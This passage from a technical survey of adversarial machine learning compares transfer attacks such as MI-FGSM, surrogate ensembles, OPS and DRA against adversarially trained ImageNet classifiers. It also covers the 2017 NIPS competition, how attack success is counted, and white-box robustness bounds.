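Single-step methods now come close to multi-step training on small images. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods on CIFAR-10 with the same network and training schedule. Under AutoAttack, the two best single-step methods, which both averaged the network's weights over time, reached 50.1% and 50.0% robust accuracy. Multi-step training reached 50.5% with weight averaging and 44.3% without it. The two single-step methods took about 40% of the training time of the multi-step method with weight averaging.

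The ImageNet results cover only much smaller budgets than the 16/255 used in 2017. Wong and colleagues reached 43.4% robust accuracy with a budget of 2/255 and 30.2% with 4/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at these budgets, even without a random start. At 6/255, training with the random start collapsed after three passes through the data, while plain FGSM training did not. This was the reverse of what they had seen on CIFAR-10, and they ran too few ImageNet experiments to explain the difference.

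## Momentum attacks on ensemble adversarially trained models

Ensemble adversarial training produced the most robust ImageNet networks available in 2017, and momentum alone was fairly ineffective against them. With a single surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled the three ensemble-trained networks on at most 26.1% of images. Dong and colleagues reached up to 40.3% by attacking six surrogates at once.

### Attacking several surrogates at once

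An image that fools several networks probably exploits something they have in common, so it is more likely to fool another network as well. Liu, Chen and colleagues built attacks on this idea in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2017). A joint attack needs one loss that covers all the surrogates, and there are three simple ways to build it. Liu, Chen and colleagues averaged the probabilities that the networks give to the correct class. Dong and colleagues proposed averaging the logits instead, and also tried averaging the losses:

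$$J_{\text{prob}} = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p_k, \qquad J_{\text{loss}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \log p_k$$

$$J_{\text{logit}} = -\log\, \operatorname{softmax}_y\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, l_k\Big)$$

Here K is the number of surrogates, $p_k$ is the probability that network k gives to the correct class y, and $l_k$ is its list of logits. The weights $w_k$ add up to 1 and are usually equal. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. MI-FGSM then runs as before on the gradient of the joint loss. Each step requires a gradient through every surrogate, so six surrogates take roughly six times as much computation as one.

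This example, which is not the explanation Dong and colleagues gave, shows how the choice can matter. Suppose there are two surrogates and two classes, and the margin is the correct class's logit minus the other class's logit. Network A has a margin of 10, so it gives the correct class a probability of 0.99995. Network B has a margin of 1 and a probability of 0.73. The table shows how fast the joint loss rises as each margin falls, which determines how much weight each network's gradient gets.

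| What the attack averages | Rate for network k | A (margin 10) | B (margin 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | $p_k(1-p_k)/(p_A+p_B)$ | 0.000026 | 0.114 |
| Losses | $(1-p_k)/2$ | 0.000023 | 0.134 |
| Logits | $(1-\bar p)/2$, with $\bar p$ computed at the average margin of 5.5 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |

If the attack averages probabilities or losses, network B's margin counts thousands of times more than network A's, so the attack follows B's gradient almost exclusively. Averaging losses makes the imbalance worse over time, because B's rate keeps rising towards 0.5 after the attack has fooled it. Averaging logits gives both margins the same weight throughout. Both rates are small in that case, but MI-FGSM normalises the gradient, so only their ratio matters. A network whose logits respond more strongly to pixel changes still has more influence.

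Dong and colleagues instead argued that averaging logits works better because logits preserve the logarithmic relationships between probabilities, so the average combines finer detail from each network. Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, attributed the advantage to a stronger gradient. In the example above, however, averaging logits gives a much smaller total gradient than averaging losses, and normalisation removes differences in size anyway. The advantage seems more likely to come from a better balance between the networks.

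The best choice may differ for targeted attacks, where averaging losses gives the most weight to networks that still resist the attack, while averaging probabilities gives them almost none. According to the competition report by Kurakin and colleagues, the third-place team in the 2017 targeted contest found that averaging losses worked better.

### The comparison on held-out networks

Dong and colleagues tested the three methods on their four ordinary networks. They attacked three of the networks together and used the fourth as the target, with a budget of 16 and ten steps. These are the success rates of MI-FGSM, in percent:

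| Held-out target | Logits | Probabilities | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 87.9 | 83.3 | 81.9 |
| Inception v4 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 72.5 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 76.5 | 73.9 | 70.8 |
| ResNet v2-152 | 69.6 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

Averaging logits also gave the highest success rate on every held-out network for FGSM and I-FGSM. Zhang and colleagues later found a larger gap with newer networks. In their test, MI-FGSM succeeded on 82.3% of images when it averaged logits, and on 72% to 74% when it averaged probabilities or losses. Attacking the surrogates one after another did slightly better, at 85.2%. Averaging logits remains common, and *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) adopts it as simple and effective.

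With the additional surrogates, iterative attacks also transferred better than FGSM even without momentum, reversing the earlier finding. With three surrogates and averaged logits, I-FGSM fooled Inception v3 on 72.1% of images, compared with 45.7% for FGSM. Against ordinary networks, using more surrogates helped about as much as adding momentum. On three of the four targets, I-FGSM with three surrogates came within about two percentage points of MI-FGSM with the best single surrogate, or beat it.

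### Six surrogates against a defended network

For the main experiment, Dong and colleagues held out one ensemble-trained network as the target and attacked the other six networks together. They averaged the six networks' logits with equal weights and used 20 steps, a decay factor of 1 and a maximum perturbation of 16. They used the same 1,000 photographs as before.

The table gives success rates, in percent, on the three held-out networks. For comparison, it includes the highest rate each attack achieved from any one of the four ordinary surrogates.

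| Attack | Surrogates | Inception v3, ens3 | Inception v3, ens4 | Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | best single | 14.6 | 13.2 | 7.5 |
| FGSM | six | 15.4 | 15.0 | 6.4 |
| I-FGSM | best single | 9.3 | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| I-FGSM | six | 18.6 | 18.7 | 9.9 |
| MI-FGSM | best single | 26.1 | 21.7 | 15.7 |
| MI-FGSM | six | 37.6 | 40.3 | 23.3 |

#### What momentum and the extra surrogates added

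With six surrogates, momentum roughly doubled the success rate of I-FGSM on all three targets. It also raised the rate more than the extra surrogates did. On ens3, for example, I-FGSM with one surrogate had a success rate of 9.3%. Momentum alone raised this to 26.1%, the extra surrogates alone raised it to 18.6%, and the two together raised it to 37.6%.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of using more surrogates. The single-surrogate attacks took 10 steps instead of 20, and their surrogates were all ordinary networks, whereas the group of six included two defended ones.

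FGSM gained almost nothing from the extra surrogates. This may explain why Tramèr and colleagues saw no benefit from attacking three networks together, since FGSM was the strongest attack in their tests.

Under the looser L2 limit, the extra surrogates did not help consistently either, and clearly improved the attack only on ens4. MI-FGM with six surrogates had success rates of 59.8%, 66.5% and 56.4% on the three defended networks, compared with 62.7%, 57.7% and 58.8% for the best single surrogates.

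The DIM paper, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), repeated the six-surrogate test on 5,000 photographs with a budget of 15. Momentum still helped, but the rates were lower. I-FGSM reached 12.9%, 15.1% and 8.8%, and MI-FGSM reached 22.8%, 26.1% and 15.8%. Reducing the budget by one is unlikely to explain the drop from 37.6% to 22.8% on ens3. The two tests also used different photographs and step sizes, so the exact figures depend on such details.

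#### Close relatives of the target

The attacker in this experiment knew nothing about the target's weights but had networks that closely resembled it. When ens3 was the target, the surrogates included ens4, which has the same architecture and was trained on examples from two of the same fixed networks. They also included the ordinary Inception v3, which was used to generate training examples for all three defended networks. Few real attackers would have surrogates this similar to their target.

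Dong and colleagues did not repeat the test with only ordinary surrogates, but later experiments show that surrogates related to the defended networks were unnecessary. *Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports attacks on three ordinary networks together (ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201). With momentum, their attack fooled the three defended networks on 54.7%, 50.2% and 39.3% of images. PGD without momentum still fooled them on 37.6%, 32.7% and 23.5%.

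These rates are higher than those of Dong and colleagues even though the surrogates were less similar to the targets. One possible reason is the step size, which was 2 instead of 0.8. Another is that Wu and colleagues selected images that their surrogates classified correctly, so the targets may have mislabelled some of them even without an attack.

The competition report also describes a test by Yerkebulan Berdibekov, a competitor who used a different iterative attack on seven ordinary networks, also with a budget of 16. His images fooled ens3 38.1% of the time and the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 23.8% of the time. Dong and colleagues got almost the same rates with two defended surrogates, although Berdibekov's percentages suggest he tested only 160 images.

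#### What "vulnerable" means

Dong and colleagues concluded that ensemble adversarially trained networks are vulnerable to black-box attacks. In their experiment, an attacker who sent no queries to the target could make it mislabel between 23% and 40% of photographs that it would otherwise classify correctly. The attacker had six networks trained on the same set of photographs as the target, could change each pixel value by up to 16, and counted any wrong label as a success.

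The defended networks still classified most of the attacked images correctly. They resisted the attack much better than ordinary networks, which MI-FGSM fooled on 70% to 88% of images with only three surrogates. Ensemble adversarial training therefore protected the networks, but less than its original tests had suggested.

Those original tests counted images that the networks mislabelled before the attack, so the figures need converting. If the strongest transfer attack that Tramèr and colleagues tried corrected none of those mistakes, it fooled about 14% of the images that ens3 had classified correctly. The same calculation gives about 12% for ens4 and 9% for the Inception-ResNet v2. The rates that Dong and colleagues measured are about three times as high, although their photographs were probably easier to classify.

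Targeted attacks, however, rarely worked on the defended networks. Dong and colleagues tripled the maximum perturbation to 48 and again used six surrogates, but MI-FGSM produced the chosen label on less than 1% of images for each defended network, compared with 11% to 18% for ordinary networks. They left targeted transfer to defended networks as an open problem.

They concluded only that the result raises new security issues for developing robust networks, and they hoped that others would use their attacks as a benchmark for new defences. They did not attack any deployed system or test networks that had undergone multi-step adversarial training.

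### The attack tracks of the 2017 competition

Google Brain organised the NIPS 2017 competition, which had separate contests for non-targeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Competitors submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 unpublished images. Attack programs could not query the defences. For each batch of 100 images, they had 500 seconds and a perturbation budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16, which the organisers picked at random.

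An attack's score was the percentage of all image-defence pairs in which the defence mislabelled the image. Dong and colleagues came first among 91 non-targeted attacks with a score of 78.2%, compared with 34.6% for the FGSM baseline. They ran MI-FGSM for ten steps on eight networks. Seven were the networks from the main experiment or close equivalents. The eighth was the single-step adversarially trained Inception v3, which had a quarter of the weight of each of the others.

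This score reflects white-box access as well as black-box transfer. Tramèr and colleagues published their ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 after the first development round, and most of the top defences built on it. The winning attack used that network as a surrogate, so it had white-box access to a central component of many defences. In the official results in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, the attack fooled the published network on 93.0% of images. It succeeded on only 13.6% against the winning defence, which the attack's team had also built.

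The competition also showed that a strong attack does not require momentum. Sangxia Huang came second with a score of 77.7%, half a point behind the winner. His attack averaged the losses of several networks and applied small random geometric distortions to the image before computing each gradient. Its lowest success rate against any defence was 34.1%, compared with 13.6% for the winner. In his own tests with a budget of 16, it fooled ens3 on 62.8% of images and ens4 on 58.1%, although neither was among his surrogates. However, he used other adversarially trained networks as surrogates and selected images that an ordinary Inception v3 classified correctly, so his rates are not directly comparable with those of Dong and colleagues.

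In the targeted contest, Dong and colleagues won with 40.2%, twice the baseline's 20.0%. Targeted examples had not transferred in their own tests, so they attacked two to five widely used public networks directly. Most of their successes probably came against defences that contained one of those networks.

### Later attacks on the same networks

The three ensemble-trained networks became standard targets for new transfer attacks, and success rates against them kept rising. DIM combines momentum with random resizing and padding. The translation-invariant attack, which Dong and other colleagues introduced in 2019, averages gradients over slightly shifted copies of the image. In practice, it does this by blurring the gradient before taking the sign. This is meant to make the changes to the image depend less on the exact parts the surrogate relies on, since defended networks may rely on different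 parts.

Wu and colleagues found that this blurring helped far more than momentum against defended networks, but less against ordinary ones. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the translation-invariant attack fooled ens3 on 45.4% of images, while the momentum attack fooled it on 24.2%. Against the ordinary Inception v3, the translation-invariant attack succeeded on 38.0% of images and the momentum attack on 50.2%. An attack's success against ordinary networks therefore doesn't reliably predict its success against defended ones.

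Their own method, the skip gradient method, changes how the attacker computes the surrogate's gradient. A residual network consists of blocks that add a computed change f(z) to their input z, so the input also passes directly through a shortcut, or skip connection. For a single value, each block multiplies the gradient by 1 + f′(z). The skip gradient method replaces this factor with

$$1 + \gamma f'(z), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

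With γ = 0.5, a gradient path through the computed parts of three blocks keeps an eighth of its usual weight, while the path through the three shortcuts keeps its full weight. Wu and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts carry more information about simple image features, which different networks are more likely to share.

They combined the skip gradient method with the translation-invariant attack, without momentum, and ran the combined attack on their three ordinary surrogates. It fooled the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 on 77.8% of images.

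More recent attacks need fewer surrogates or a smaller perturbation budget. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Resized-Diverse-Inputs, Diversity-Ensemble and Region Fitting* (2021) reports success rates of at least 78% against six defence models, using images made on the ordinary Inception-ResNet v2 alone. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) uses two ordinary Inception networks. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) uses four small ordinary networks, two of them vision transformers, and a budget of only 8. Its attack, NAMEA, keeps the momentum update and merges gradients from the image regions each surrogate relies on most with gradients from the remaining regions.

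The table gives success rates in percent for five of these attacks.

| Attack | Surrogates | Inception v3, ens3 | Inception v3, ens4 | Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, 2017 | six, two of them ensemble-trained | 37.6 | 40.3 | 23.3 |
| MI-FGSM with DIM, 2018 | six, two of them ensemble-trained | 44.6 | 44.5 | 39.4 |
| Translation-invariant with skip gradients, 2020 | three ordinary | 87.7 | 85.1 | 77.8 |
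| Multi-scale transformation, 2025 | two ordinary | 89.5 | 90.0 | 82.5 |
| NAMEA, 2025 (budget of 8) | four ordinary | 66.2 | 66.3 | 68.9 |

NAMEA's figures may include some images that the targets already mislabelled, because the test used one randomly chosen photograph per class. But the method of combining surrogates still matters. A simple average with the same four surrogates and budget reached 49.3%, 48.9% and 56.3%.

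In a note added to their paper in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues reported that the accuracy of their best ImageNet network fell to 22% under the attack by Wu and colleagues. They wrote that ensemble adversarial training still improves robustness to such attacks, but that multi-step adversarial training, which had since been applied to ImageNet, had superseded it.

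## Whether multi-step adversarial training removes the weakness

Dong and colleagues attacked ensemble-trained networks that had learned from one-step adversarial examples, so their 2018 result does not cover networks with multi-step training. Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether such networks share the weakness. Djilani and colleagues report that MI-FGSM fools such a network on 1.5% of images. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, an adversarially trained network mislabels 40.6% of the images that MI-FGSM produces. Most of this gap comes from how the two studies count errors, but they also use different perturbation budgets, surrogates and training methods.

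### Attacks from an ordinary surrogate

Djilani and colleagues ran thirteen black-box attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Nine were transfer attacks, two used only queries to the target, and two combined queries with surrogates. The transfer attacks all used the same ordinary surrogate, a WideResNet-50-2, and ran for ten steps with a decay factor of 1.

The first experiment tested attacks on two ResNet-50 networks. One had ordinary training, and the other came from a 2020 study by Salman and colleagues, who used the multi-step adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues. The table lists success rates in percent, first on the ordinary network and then on the robust one.

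| Attack | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.8 → 1.5 | 77.3 → 3.5 | 88.8 → 10.5 |
| DIM | 71.3 → 1.9 | 87.1 → 4.2 | 94.6 → 12.1 |
| Translation-invariant | 43.6 → 2.3 | 66.4 → 4.7 | 83.5 → 15.6 |
| LGV | 90.1 → 1.3 | 98.1 → 5.3 | 99.7 → 15.2 |
| TREMBA | 89.6 → 3.6 | 99.5 → 9.5 | 99.8 → 32.7 |

LGV trains the surrogate for a few more rounds at a high learning rate, saves many versions along the way and attacks those. TREMBA, one of the two hybrid attacks, uses surrogates to learn a compact description of useful changes to the input, then searches among them by querying the target.

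Djilani and colleagues highlight a fall in LGV's success rate from 87.39% on an ordinary ResNet-50 to 2.17% on a robust ResNet-18. These models differ in architecture as well as training. Comparing the ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust ResNet-50 avoids this problem and shows an even larger fall. Another of their tables lists slightly higher rates for the robust ResNet-50 at 4/255, 1.7% for MI-FGSM and 2.9% for LGV, but the conclusion is the same.

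Extra computation did little to strengthen the attacks. At 16/255, running MI-FGSM for five times as many steps raised its success rate on the robust network from 10.5% to 12.7%. At 4/255, the two hybrid attacks had success rates of 2.6% and 5.2% with four times their usual computation.

#### How much of this is the budget

The budget matters a great deal. Going from 4/255 to 16/255 multiplied MI-FGSM's success rate on the robust network by about seven.

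At 16/255, MI-FGSM succeeds about as often on the robust ResNet-50 as it did on the ensemble-trained networks. Its success rate of 10.5% is near the middle of the 7.8% to 15.2% range that Dong and colleagues measured with Inception v3 as the surrogate. The 1.5% rate is therefore due in large part to the smaller budget, and comparing it directly with the 2018 results would exaggerate the benefit of multi-step training.

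The benefit is easier to see with stronger attacks. The translation-invariant attack fooled the ens3 network on 45.4% of images in the tests by Wu and colleagues, but the robust ResNet-50 on only 15.6%. Combined with skip gradients and three surrogates, it fooled the ensemble-trained networks on 78% to 88%. None of the nine transfer attacks that Djilani and colleagues ran from ordinary surrogates came close to those rates on a network with multi-step training, even at 16/255. The comparison is rough because these studies used different photographs, surrogates and ways of counting, but the difference is large.

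#### Newer robust networks

Djilani and colleagues then tested nine robust models from RobustBench. The table gives results for seven of them, in percent. The AutoAttack column shows how often an attacker with full access succeeds.

| Target | AutoAttack, 4/255 | MI-FGSM, 4/255 | MI-FGSM, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5 | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8 | 1.7 | 11.2 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9 | 1.3 | 10.0 |
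| ViT-S with convolutional first layers | 34.8 | 0.9 | 6.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Swin-L | 26.0 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L mixed | 25.5 | 2.0 | 6.2 |

The first three networks had standard multi-step training. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, which combined adversarial training with heavy data augmentation, large-scale pretraining and weight averaging, resisted MI-FGSM about three times as well at 16/255. Size alone seems to matter less, since larger versions of the same robust architecture resisted AutoAttack better, but most black-box attacks worked about as well on them as on the smaller versions.

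Networks with better white-box robustness generally also resist transfer better, but the mixed model in the last row is an exception. It combines the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one to recover some accuracy on clean images. AutoAttack succeeds slightly less often on it than on Swin-L, but MI-FGSM at 4/255 succeeds more than three times as often. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the model's ordinary network shares weaknesses with the ordinary surrogate.

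### Attacks from a robust surrogate

All of these transfer attacks used surrogates without adversarial training. Robust networks are also public, so an attacker who suspects the target is robust can use one as the surrogate. Djilani and colleagues tested this by replacing an ordinary WideResNet-101-2 surrogate with a robust one. The budget stayed at 4/255, and the table shows MI-FGSM's success rates in percent.

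| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 51.6 | 16.0 |
| ResNet-18, robust | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L, robust | 0.6 | 9.7 |
| Swin-L, robust | 0.5 | 8.9 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L mixed | 2.0 | 7.6 |

Against the robust ResNet-18, MI-FGSM did as well from a robust surrogate with a budget of 4/255 as from an ordinary surrogate with 16/255. Across all eleven attacks and four robust targets in this experiment, robust surrogates raised the average success rate by about 6.5 percentage points, from roughly 1.5% to 7.9%. Against the ordinary ResNet-50, they lowered it by an average of 35 points.

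The mixed model was the easiest of the four robust targets for MI-FGSM to fool when the surrogate was an ordinary model and the hardest when the surrogate was robust. A robustness ranking based on transfer attacks can therefore depend on the choice of surrogate.

Changing the surrogate also mattered far more than improving the attack. On the ordinary ResNet-50, with an ordinary surrogate, VMI-FGSM succeeded on 61.2% of images and MI-FGSM on 51.6%. On Swin-L, with the robust surrogate, both succeeded on 8.9%. Admix, which blends the image with others before computing gradients, did better than both on the ordinary network but reached only 8.2% on Swin-L.

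#### Why robustness in the surrogate helps

Djilani and colleagues attribute the gain to weaknesses that robust networks are more likely to share with each other. An attack on a robust surrogate has to find changes that still work after adversarial training, whereas an attack on an ordinary surrogate tends to find changes that the target has already been trained to resist.

They support this by comparing gradients on 1,000 images. The gradients of robust targets were closer in direction to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary surrogates, even when the architectures were very different. But they measured this at the original photographs, and a ten-step attack also depends on gradients at the altered images.

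Two of the attacks provide better evidence because they modify the surrogate before or during the attack. GHOST randomly rescales the network's skip connections at each step. This preserved most of the robust surrogate's resistance, with ten such variants averaging 51.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. LGV trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate, which reduced robust accuracy to zero in all ten versions tested.

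The two attacks started from the same robust network but gave opposite results. On Swin-L, switching to the robust surrogate raised GHOST from 0.5% to 8.2% and LGV only from 1.1% to 1.6%. On the ordinary ResNet-50, GHOST fell from 49.4% to 18.0%, while LGV still reached 81.3%. The network's architecture and origin cannot explain the difference, since both attacks shared them. A much better explanation is how much robustness the surrogate still has when the attack is run.

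#### How large the remaining weakness is

The highest success rate on Swin-L was 12.6%. It came from BASES, the second hybrid attack, which uses queries to adjust the weight of each surrogate in a group. BASES reached 12.6% with the robust group, compared with 1.3% with ten ordinary surrogates. The robust group included Swin-B, a smaller network from the same family as Swin-L with the same kind of robust training, so the attacker again had a surrogate similar to the target. MI-FGSM still reached 8.9% with only the WideResNet as a surrogate.

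A robust surrogate therefore recovers some of the success rate that an attacker loses against a robust target, but far from all of it. MI-FGSM's success rates on the four robust targets were roughly a quarter to two fifths of AutoAttack's. The attacker must also guess correctly whether the target is robust, because a robust surrogate is a poor choice against an ordinary model.

That trade-off may be specific to strongly robust surrogates, the only kind Djilani and colleagues tested. Training with very small perturbations can make a network a better surrogate more generally. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also argues that robust models can become better surrogates for attacks.

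Sitawarin and colleagues report a less favourable figure for adversarial training in *PubDef*, which evaluated defences against attacks from 24 public models using 11 attack algorithms. On ImageNet, the best adversarially trained model classified only 36% of images correctly under the strongest transfer attack. The other 64% include images the model would have mislabelled without an attack. Even so, the result suggests that testing a robust model with one or two surrogates can miss the most damaging ones.

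### The benchmark's adversarially trained network

Wang and colleagues' benchmark tested an adversarially trained network on attacks made on an ordinary ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. The network mislabelled about 40% of images under both I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, probably because it already mislabelled most of those images without an attack. Under OPS, it mislabelled 60.9%.

#### One set of predictions, two success rates

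A hypothetical test on 1,000 images shows how much the benchmark's count of errors can differ from Djilani and colleagues' count of changed labels.

| Before the attack | After the attack | Images | Counts as an error | Counts as a changed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 600 | no | no |
| Correct | Wrong | 20 | yes | yes |
| Wrong | Same wrong label | 365 | yes | no |
| Wrong | Different wrong label | 10 | yes | yes |
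| Wrong | Correct | 5 | no | yes |

Three ways of measuring success give different rates for the same network and attack. Counting errors gives 20 + 365 + 10 = 395 images, a success rate of 39.5%. Counting changed labels gives 20 + 10 + 5 = 35 images, or 3.5%. The method of Dong and colleagues, which starts from correctly classified images, gives 20 out of 620, or 3.2%.

Nearly all of the gap comes from the 365 images that kept the same wrong label.

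#### Estimating the clean error rate

Wang and colleagues do not report the clean error rate of their adversarially trained network. Its lowest error rate under any of their non-targeted attacks was 38.4%, for ADA, which trains a second network to generate the changes. If ADA barely affected the adversarially trained network, the clean error rate was also about 38.4%.

The table uses that assumption to estimate what percentage of the correctly classified images each attack fooled. For example, MI-FGSM added 2.2 percentage points to an assumed clean error rate of 38.4%, so it fooled an estimated 3.6% of the remaining 61.6% of images. The calculation also assumes that no attack corrected an existing mistake. All figures are percentages.

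| Attack | Errors, ordinary Inception v3 | Errors, adversarially trained network | Estimated share of correct images fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 17.7 | 39.7 | 2 |
| MI-FGSM | 37.4 | 40.6 | 4 |
| MEF | 91.4 | 47.6 | 15 |
| GRA | 81.9 | 49.7 | 18 |
| OPS | 98.7 | 60.9 | 37 |
| DRA | 95.0 | 70.8 | 53 |

The estimates for weak attacks are sensitive to the assumed clean error rate. If it were 35%, MI-FGSM's share would be about 9% instead of 4%, while OPS's share would rise only from 37% to 40%.

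Under either assumption, MI-FGSM is a weak attack on this network, which agrees with the results of Djilani and colleagues. OPS and DRA produce error rates 20 to 30 points higher than MI-FGSM's, and a high clean error rate cannot explain that difference because it affects all the attacks equally.

Targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen label, also suggest that most methods barely affect this network. Almost all of those in the benchmark succeeded on it at most 0.3% of the time, even with 300 steps. The clean error rate inflates these figures much less than those for untargeted attacks, because an image that the network already mislabels rarely has the attacker's chosen label. OPS is again the exception, at 45.2%. That figure is hard to interpret because OPS succeeded less often on every ordinary target model except its own surrogate, reaching at most 34.3%.

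#### How OPS works

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of model augmentation, which Lin and colleagues had applied by scaling the image. Its method, OPS, creates many altered versions of the surrogate.

Changing the weights of a large network many times would be cumbersome, so OPS transforms the image in different ways before it enters the network. If f is the surrogate and τ is an operation such as resizing, then f(τ(x)) behaves like a slightly different model applied to x. Adding a fixed random change δ to x before applying τ gives another such model.

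At each step, OPS draws $N_e$ random changes and, for each of them, $N_p$ operations. It averages the gradients of all these combinations with the gradient at the current image:

$$\bar g_t = \frac{1}{N_e N_p + 1}\Big[\nabla_x J(x'_t, y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N_e}\sum_{j=1}^{N_p} \nabla_x J\big(\tau_{ij}(x'_t + \delta_i),\, y\big)\Big]$$

MI-FGSM then runs as usual, with this average in place of the single gradient.

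The operations include common data augmentations, the scaled copies of Lin and colleagues, and the random resizing and padding of DIM. OPS can chain several operations, such as resizing an image and then scaling its pixel values. It draws equally from chains of different lengths so that the altered models include mild and strong variations. It also samples the random changes from neighbourhoods of several sizes around the image.

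This takes much more computation than MI-FGSM. Ten steps with five random changes and five operations require 10 × (5 × 5 + 1) = 260 gradients, compared with ten for MI-FGSM. Guo and colleagues tried up to 30 changes and 30 operations, which require 9,010 gradients.

The theoretical argument for OPS is weaker than its results. Guo and colleagues define the distance between two models as the difference between their average losses:

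$$d(h_1, h_2) = |F(h_1) - F(h_2)|$$

Here F(h) is model h's average loss over all images. The surrogate and target both classify well, so both have a low average loss and the distance between them is small. However, two models can have the same average loss while making their mistakes on completely different images. The distance between them would then be zero even if no adversarial example transferred from one to the other. An ordinary network and a robust one could also be close by this measure, even though the results from ordinary surrogates show that attacks can transfer poorly between them.

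#### What the network can tell us about multi-step training

DRA was the only attack in the table to beat OPS on the adversarially trained network, where it was ten points stronger. On ordinary targets it was weaker than OPS, with 75.3% against 90.6% on ViT. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients match the direction in which images become more or less typical of their class. Its result resembles the pattern in the experiments with robust surrogates, where the surrogate's properties mattered more than the update rule. Combining several ordinary surrogates helped far less. When Wang and colleagues attacked four together with a simple average, the adversarially trained network's error rate rose only to 43.4%.

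The network may not have had multi-step training. Wang and colleagues cite Wong and colleagues' paper on single-step training with a random start, which covered ImageNet budgets of only 2/255 and 4/255. If the benchmark used one of those networks, its attack budget was at least four times the one used in training.

The high error rates under OPS and DRA are good evidence that some adversarially trained networks remain vulnerable to transfer attacks at 16/255, but they do not show how well multi-step training would protect a network against the same attacks. Djilani and colleagues tested networks with multi-step training, but not against OPS or DRA, and they reported results with robust surrogates only at 4/255. Running all of these attacks on single-step and multi-step versions of one architecture, with the same budget and images, would isolate the effect of the training method.

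### What white-box robustness guarantees

White-box robustness limits what a transfer attack can do, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. For a given target, let S*(ε) be the share of correctly classified images that at least one allowed change would turn into errors. A transferred example that stays within the budget is one of those allowed changes. If it fools the target on an image, that image is already part of S*(ε), so

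$$S_{\text{transfer}}(\varepsilon) \le S^*(\varepsilon)$$

Suppose someone proves that no change within 4/255 can fool a network on 75 out of 100 correctly classified images. Then no transfer attack with that budget can succeed on more than the other 25. This limit holds regardless of the attack's gradients, momentum or number of surrogates, because these only affect which allowed change the attacker finds.

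An attack cannot provide such a proof. It finds some of the harmful changes and may miss others, so its success rate has the same upper limit:

$$S_{\text{test}}(\varepsilon) \le S^*(\varepsilon)$$

These two inequalities don't determine whether the white-box test or the transfer attack will have the higher success rate. If S* is 40% and a white-box test finds harmful changes for only 26% of images, a transfer attack could still succeed on up to 40%. Tramèr and colleagues found, for example, that transferred examples fooled a single-step Inception v3 more often than its own one-step examples did.

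Computing S* exactly is impractical. Djilani and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Developers therefore rely on attacks strong enough to come close to S*, and on rules that exclude defences likely to make those attacks unreliable.

According to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, RobustBench accepts only models that generally have non-zero gradients, involve no randomness in their calculations and do not run an optimisation procedure on each input. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, but the maintainers make an exception for defences with concrete proofs. They also invite researchers to submit attacks tailored to a particular model, especially when AutoAttack displays a warning that it may have overestimated the model's robustness.

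The results of Djilani and colleagues give no sign that AutoAttack missed a large weakness in the networks they tested. Square, a query attack that changes random square patches, needs no gradients, so it is a natural test for misleading gradients. At 4/255 it fooled the robust ResNet-50 on 16.1% of images, while AutoAttack succeeded on 43.8%. AutoAttack also had a much higher success rate than Square on the six other robust networks for which they list both figures. The transfer attacks from robust surrogates also succeeded much less often than AutoAttack. A better attack could still find weaknesses that all of these methods missed.

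A white-box result also applies only up to the budget of the test. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, and many others, so S* cannot fall as the budget grows. On the mixed model, AutoAttack succeeded on 25.5% of images at 4/255. TREMBA succeeded on 26.3% at 16/255 without access to the model's gradients, using twice its usual number of queries. A network can therefore have a sound AutoAttack result at 4/255 and still be open to black-box attacks at 16/255.

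## Hyperparameter stealing: Wang and Gong

Djilani and colleagues fooled robust networks more often when they used a robust surrogate. Knowing how a developer trained a model can therefore help an attacker, so the developer might keep those details secret. Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker can calculate one such detail from a finished model and its training data. They did not study adversarially trained networks or make adversarial examples, so their result is only indirectly relevant to transfer attacks.

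### The setting that the attack recovers

A hyperparameter is a setting that shapes training but that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. Wang and Gong's attack recovers the hyperparameter λ in training objectives of this form:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = L(X, y, w) + \lambda R(w)$$

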